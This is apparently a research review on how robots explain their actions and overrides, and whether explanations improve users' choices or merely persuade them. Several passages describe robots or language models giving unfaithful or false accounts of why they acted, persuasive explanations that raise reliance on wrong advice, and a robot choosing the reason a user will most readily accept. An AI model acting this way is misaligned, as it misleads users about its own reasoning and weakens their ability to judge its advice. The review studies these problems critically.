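Returning control to the user needs as much care as overriding them. If the user is still pushing the joystick fully forward when the guest leans back, an arm that responds instantly will jerk forward with a full bowl. The arm could instead speed up gradually, or wait until the user releases the joystick and pushes it again. After a complete stop, requiring a new push also fits the general rule in the European Union's regulation that someone has to restart a machine deliberately.

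The arm also has to avoid announcing the same override repeatedly. On the building site, a visibility figure that wavered between 0.59 and 0.61 would make the robot slow down and speed up every few moments, with a notice each time. The designer could make it wait until the figure reached 0.65 before returning to normal speed. This wouldn't weaken the protection, since 0.65 is stricter than the limit of 0.6, but the robot would have to mention the higher figure if someone asked when it would speed up.

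A log that the user can read would help when overrides are too brief or too frequent to discuss as they happen. It should list what the user asked for, what the arm did and why. If the log shows that the same chair made the arm slow down on 30 of the last 40 trips, the user can move the chair.

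## Testing whether explanations lead to better choices

A robot could explain everything it does clearly and in good time, and its users might still make no better choices than before. Most experiments on robot explanations can't rule this out, because they measure whether people liked an explanation, trusted the robot or did what it recommended.

People can like an explanation that teaches them nothing, and they can trust a robot more for reasons unrelated to its advice. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed at planned moments. Robots that acknowledged a failure were rated more trustworthy and intelligent than robots that carried on regardless, even when the acknowledgment was only that something might have gone wrong. Preferring such a robot is reasonable, but the ratings don't show whether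 anyone became better at noticing its mistakes.

Compliance is also a poor sign that an explanation has improved people's choices. In the table-carrying experiment, everyone whose robot could give an order without a reason ended up doing the task the robot's way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a stricter standard, under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. People who accept everything an accurate system recommends will score well without having to tell right advice from wrong.

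### Crossing right and wrong advice with what people do

To test for this, researchers need a robot that is sometimes wrong, and they need to count separately how often people follow its right and wrong advice. In a hypothetical case, a robot advises on 100 decisions between two methods and recommends the better method in 80 of them. Without an explanation, people follow 60 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90 percent. With an informative explanation, people follow 75 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice.

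| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 48 | 72 | 60 |
| Right advice, rejected | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Good outcomes | 56 | 74 | 74 |

Both explanations raise the number of good outcomes from 56 to 74, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only this total. But the persuasive explanation also raises the number of times people follow wrong advice from 12 to 18, while the informative one lowers it from 12 to 6. The persuasive explanation doesn't help people judge which advice to accept. It improves the total only because the robot is usually right. People accept its advice 30 more times in every 100 decisions, which leads to 24 more good choices and 6 more bad ones.

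A user with a reliable robot and little at stake might welcome that improvement, but it disappears if the robot gets worse. If a faulty sensor left the robot right in only 40 of 100 decisions, people would make 48 good choices without an explanation and 42 with the persuasive explanation. They would make 72 with the informative one, provided they could still tell right advice from wrong as well as before. The improvement can also disappear if bad advice is dangerous. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the persuasive explanation raises the total harm in the original case from 92 units to 98, while the informative one lowers it to 50.

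A simple way to measure what people have learned is to subtract how often they follow wrong advice from how often they follow right advice. The difference is zero for the persuasive explanation and 45 percentage points for the informative one. In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment with a delivery robot, explanations increased this difference from 12 to 64 percentage points.

A test needs wrong advice backed by reasons as believable as those for the right advice, unlike the remarks about weather and radios in the driving-assistance studies. It also needs enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance, which is the more worrying failure. If a robot is right 80 percent of the time, participants have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Researchers could make the robot wrong more often, but participants may then notice and become warier than they would be with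 a real product.

### Measuring understanding and fit with the user's values

When the right advice depends on the user's priorities, researchers could give the same explanation to someone willing to wait 20 minutes to avoid a spill and to someone willing to wait only five, and see whether they choose differently. If both agree to let the robot carry the item slowly, the explanation has probably persuaded at least one of them to choose against their own priorities.

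Testing whether explanations lead to better choices requires asking people about their priorities before the robot recommends anything, since later answers may echo the recommendation. People can also change their minds for good reasons once they learn the drawbacks of the method they prefer. Asking again after a week of meals would help to distinguish a real change of mind from an echo, because someone who was only talked into having the robot carry food slowly may want to return to their original choice.

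Users can agree with a recommendation without understanding it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies how people choose between AI advisers on questions with no single correct answer, cites evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A test should therefore include some right recommendations with wrong reasons. For example, if the arm recommends carrying a bowl slowly because it is full, but the bowl is half empty, an attentive user should object to the reason even if they still want the bowl carried slowly.

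Researchers can check understanding by asking users how often each method spills, how long it takes and how sure the robot arm is. They can then ask something the explanation didn't cover, such as what the arm would recommend for a cold drink. A person who recalls the figures but can't answer the new question has memorized the explanation without learning how to use it.

### Explanations that raised reliance

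In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the invented case, except that it used an AI system for judging car prices in place of a robot. Each of 240 people looked at 16 advertisements for used cars and decided whether each price was reasonable. The system gave its verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants also read an explanation. Some saw two further verdicts from the system, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the written details.

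| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| With an explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Without the two extra verdicts | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| With the two extra verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% |

Explanations increased correct decisions by about 3 percentage points. But Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, since the effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ significantly between the two. The extra verdicts came even closer to pure persuasion. They had an effect only when the two verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have taken agreement as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had made the system wrong just as often when the verdicts agreed as when they disagreed.

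The experiment also shows that total scores can mislead. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have been right 75 percent of the time, while the four groups of participants averaged between 62 and 67 percent. Almost anything that made people more likely to accept the verdicts would have raised their scores. The results for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts. Explanations might have changed the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 40 percent to as low as about 32 percent or as high as about 44 percent.

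Earlier studies of AI advice had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. In another meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. The explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI system's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the system after persuasive explanations than after neutral ones or none.

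One likely cause is that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent, according to earlier findings described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). The paper proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the hope that a sceptical user will examine them more critically and stop rejecting good advice.

This is consistent with the delivery-robot result, because that robot's explanations gave people figures they could check its advice against, as well as arguments for it.

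### People who follow faulty robots

The best-known evidence that people over-rely on robots comes from a mock fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it make this mistake minutes earlier.

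In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken. People began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

It is less clear that everyone in the main experiment made a mistake. The robot pointed to an exit, and a person in a smoky corridor might reasonably assume that a building's guide robot knows which exits are safe. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made errors. Volunteers may also go along with a robot because they are in a study. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review of trust among older adults,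 mentions an experiment in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task with a known correct answer. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw a rapid series of images from a simulated drone, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it had been. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement 58 percent of the time and their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent, even though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

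These figures imply that people gave way to about 72 percent of the robot's correct objections and 53 percent of its mistaken ones, so they could partly tell the difference. Their accuracy still fell by 18 points, because the robot objected at random and most of their initial answers were right, which made most of its objections mistaken. The robot gave no reasons beyond remarks such as "I don't agree". Disagreement alone can evidently change many of people's answers, so researchers who test an explanation need a comparison group that hears the robot disagree without explaining why.

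A robot's manner can have a similar effect. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search for coded cubes with a robot dog that was either good or bad at finding them. The dog also either followed the student around and celebrated their finds or kept its distance. It then recommended answers to visual puzzles, five of them wrong. Students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as students who had worked with a competent one. Those whose dog had been incompetent and aloof copied fewer. In an experiment on explanations, a robot that gives reasons may also seem more attentive than one that stays silent, so researchers could mistake the effect of attention for the effect of the reasons.

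People may not forgive a friendly robot's errors when more is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* reports a study in which older adults liked a sociable robot but lost trust in it after it made a mistake with medication. The students with the robot dog risked only a wrong answer in a puzzle, and the researchers had told them that the robot was still learning.

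### When an explanation changes beliefs but not choices

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot telling a user to take medication at 4 p.m., though the user remembered 5 p.m. One version of the robot only restated the time. The other gave details from its records, including that someone had updated the schedule from an iPad using the family's shared account. Participants then decided what they would do in the user's place.

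Of the 166 people who chose between the two times, 68 percent followed the robot. The detailed account reduced the share who blamed the user's memory or another user mistake from 50 percent to 22 percent, and raised the share who suspected that someone else had changed the robot's information from 5 percent to 35 percent. But the share who followed the robot fell only from 73 percent to 63 percent, which was not a significant difference. Of the 35 people who suspected that someone else had changed the information, 12 would still have taken the medication at the time the robot gave.

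The detailed explanation had no apparent effect on people's choices, but it told them about the shared account, which a careful user would want to check. A study that measured only choices would have missed this. The researchers describe the results as overtrust, but the video never reveals which time was correct, so nobody can tell how many people chose wrongly. Participants were also doubting a fictional person's memory, which is easier than doubting their own. The most sensible response was to call the pharmacist or read the label, but the questionnaire had no option for this except "other".

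### Whether the stated reason produced the action

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is the one that produced the robot's action. A reason can be true and convincing without being faithful. Suppose the soup arm slows down because its battery is low, but tells the user that the bowl is full. The bowl is full, and a full bowl is a good reason to go slowly, but when the user pours some soup back, the arm is still slow. A user who relies on an unfaithful reason will try the wrong remedy and wrongly predict what the robot does next.

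Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the stated cause and seeing whether the action changes. If the arm plans the same slow carry for a half-empty bowl, the full bowl was probably not the reason. But if either of two causes is enough to produce the action, removing just one changes nothing, so the tester has to remove both at once.

Explanations that a program reads from the planner or the safety controller's record have an advantage here because they use the same data as the decision. A language model that writes an explanation afterwards lacks this link. It produces a likely account from whatever logs it receives and may fill gaps with plausible details.

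Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, measured how often this happens on a household robot. They staged 20 situations in a studio apartment, such as an obstacle in the robot's way or a person who refused to help it. They ran each with three different instructions and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 questions. Because they had caused the problems themselves, they knew the true answers. They compared three ways of explaining:

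| Method | Found the true cause | Included a false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 s |
| Every part of the robot explains itself, and a language model combines the answers | 92% | 32% | 10.1 s |
| A selector picks the one part that should explain | 97% | 7% | 1.7 s |

In one situation, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger. Both the selector's explanation and the combined explanation gave this cause, but the combined one also included a false statement that the robot's plan had been wrong. A user who heard this might unplug the robot and then waste time rewording a good request.

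The best method still used language models to explain planning and navigation, but gave them only the relevant records. For the skill of asking people for help, it used a causal model, which works out what would have happened if some condition had been different. The single language model had particular difficulty with that skill. All three methods used phi4, a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, and a larger model might make fewer mistakes. Three of the researchers marked the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers did not test whether users could spot the false statements, and most of the situations involved failures rather than choices between two workable methods.

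Research on people's reactions to robots' explanations has mostly ignored faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches the robot's actual reasoning. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. Robots with this ability can fit an explanation to what the user already thinks. All eight studies asked people for their reactions, but none checked faithfulness. The review's scoring is rough, since it counts an explanation's believability as tested whenever a study included people. The gap it identifies is still serious, because a robot that can model a user's beliefs is also well equipped to pick the reason that the user will most readily accept.

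### Whether people can predict the robot

People who understand why a robot acts should be better at predicting what it will do. Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiBRIDGE* with a robot that joins group conversations. A neural network decides whether the robot addresses one person or everybody, and what it does, such as asking or answering a question. The researchers built decision trees that imitate the network and used GPT-5.4 to turn the paths through these trees into sentences. One kind of explanation described the final decision in a single step. The other, which the researchers call hierarchical, went through the smaller decisions that led to it.

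Twenty people watched clips of the robot talking with two others. In 80 comparisons of the two explanations for the same clip, they chose the hierarchical one 45 times and the single-step one 23 times, found both acceptable 7 times, and found neither acceptable 5 times. In another task, the clip stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants read an explanation of what it was about to do, with the answer blanked out. They predicted the robot's behaviour no better with either kind of explanation than with none.

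So people can clearly prefer an explanation that doesn't measurably help them. But the prediction test was weak, because each person made only two predictions with each kind of explanation. The researchers also point out that several replies are often reasonable at the same point in a conversation, which would make the robot hard to predict even for someone who understood it well. Another possible cause is that the decision tree or the language model used to produce the sentences distorted the network's reasons.

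A soup arm would be an easier subject because it has few options and clear causes. Researchers could describe a new bowl, a new guest or a longer route and ask users to predict what the arm will recommend. A user who predicts correctly may still not know whether the recommendation suits them, so this test can supplement the comparison of right and wrong advice but can't replace it.

### Weaknesses that many of the studies share

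Much of the evidence comes from people watching videos online, and those who watched the medication video did not have to take a pill themselves. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a physical robot and a projected one in how often people yielded to it. This offers some reassurance about studies that use screens, but their projected robot was as tall as the physical one and responded to people's choices.

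*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that many studies of trust in robots have used scripts, simulations or a hidden person at the controls. The evacuation robot and the robot dog both had hidden operators. A hidden operator lets researchers produce exactly the errors they want, but the robot has no reasoning of its own, so researchers can't test whether its explanations are faithful.

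Sessions are also short. In half an hour, people don't have time to see whether a robot's warnings come true, or to get tired of the warnings and start ignoring them. An explanation that persuades people on the first day might teach them something over a month, if they can compare what the robot predicted with what happened. They might equally stop paying attention to it.

In many of the more rigorous experiments, researchers assign preferences to participants. They can then score choices against a correct answer, but someone applying an assigned price list may reason more carefully than someone who is hungry and used to having soup quickly. Letting people keep their own preferences is more realistic but makes mistakes harder to identify. A study could do both, assigning preferences in the first part and letting participants use their own in the second.

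Finally, few participants are disabled or old, although many of these robots are meant to serve people who are. *When to Explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. The researchers took a mobile robot into the homes of eight people, averaging 82 years old, who lived independently in sheltered housing in Spain. Each person asked the robot to fetch objects five times. The researchers made it fail to grasp the object on one trip and fail to reach its destination on another, and varied what it said before, during and after.

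At home, people mostly wanted the robot to be quick and say little. One asked the researchers to let it fetch a bottle, adding, "don't overwhelm me any further". But when it failed, they wanted to know why so they could do something about it. Several also wanted to tell the robot where things were, since they knew their homes better than it did.

Six of the eight later discussed the robot in two groups of three, and the groups disagreed about explanations. One group favoured longer ones, and the person who had felt overwhelmed now liked the talking because "you have company". The other group wanted explanations as short as possible, or none at all, even after a failure. One member of that group had said at home that the robot should report any obstacle so that they could go and look.

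The researchers conclude that people form such preferences in a particular setting rather than bringing fixed ones to it. With eight people, it is hard to tell whether someone changed their mind or was influenced by the group. But a robot that asks its user once, during setup, how much to explain could easily record an answer that no longer holds a week later.

This study used a physical robot with older users in real homes, but it did not measure whether anyone made a better choice. Some participants also thought the robot was meant for people less mobile than themselves. A follow-up could build on users' wish to deal with obstacles by testing whether they move the right one after the robot explains why it failed. Researchers could compare this with what users do when the robot gives no cause or, in a harmless test, the wrong one.
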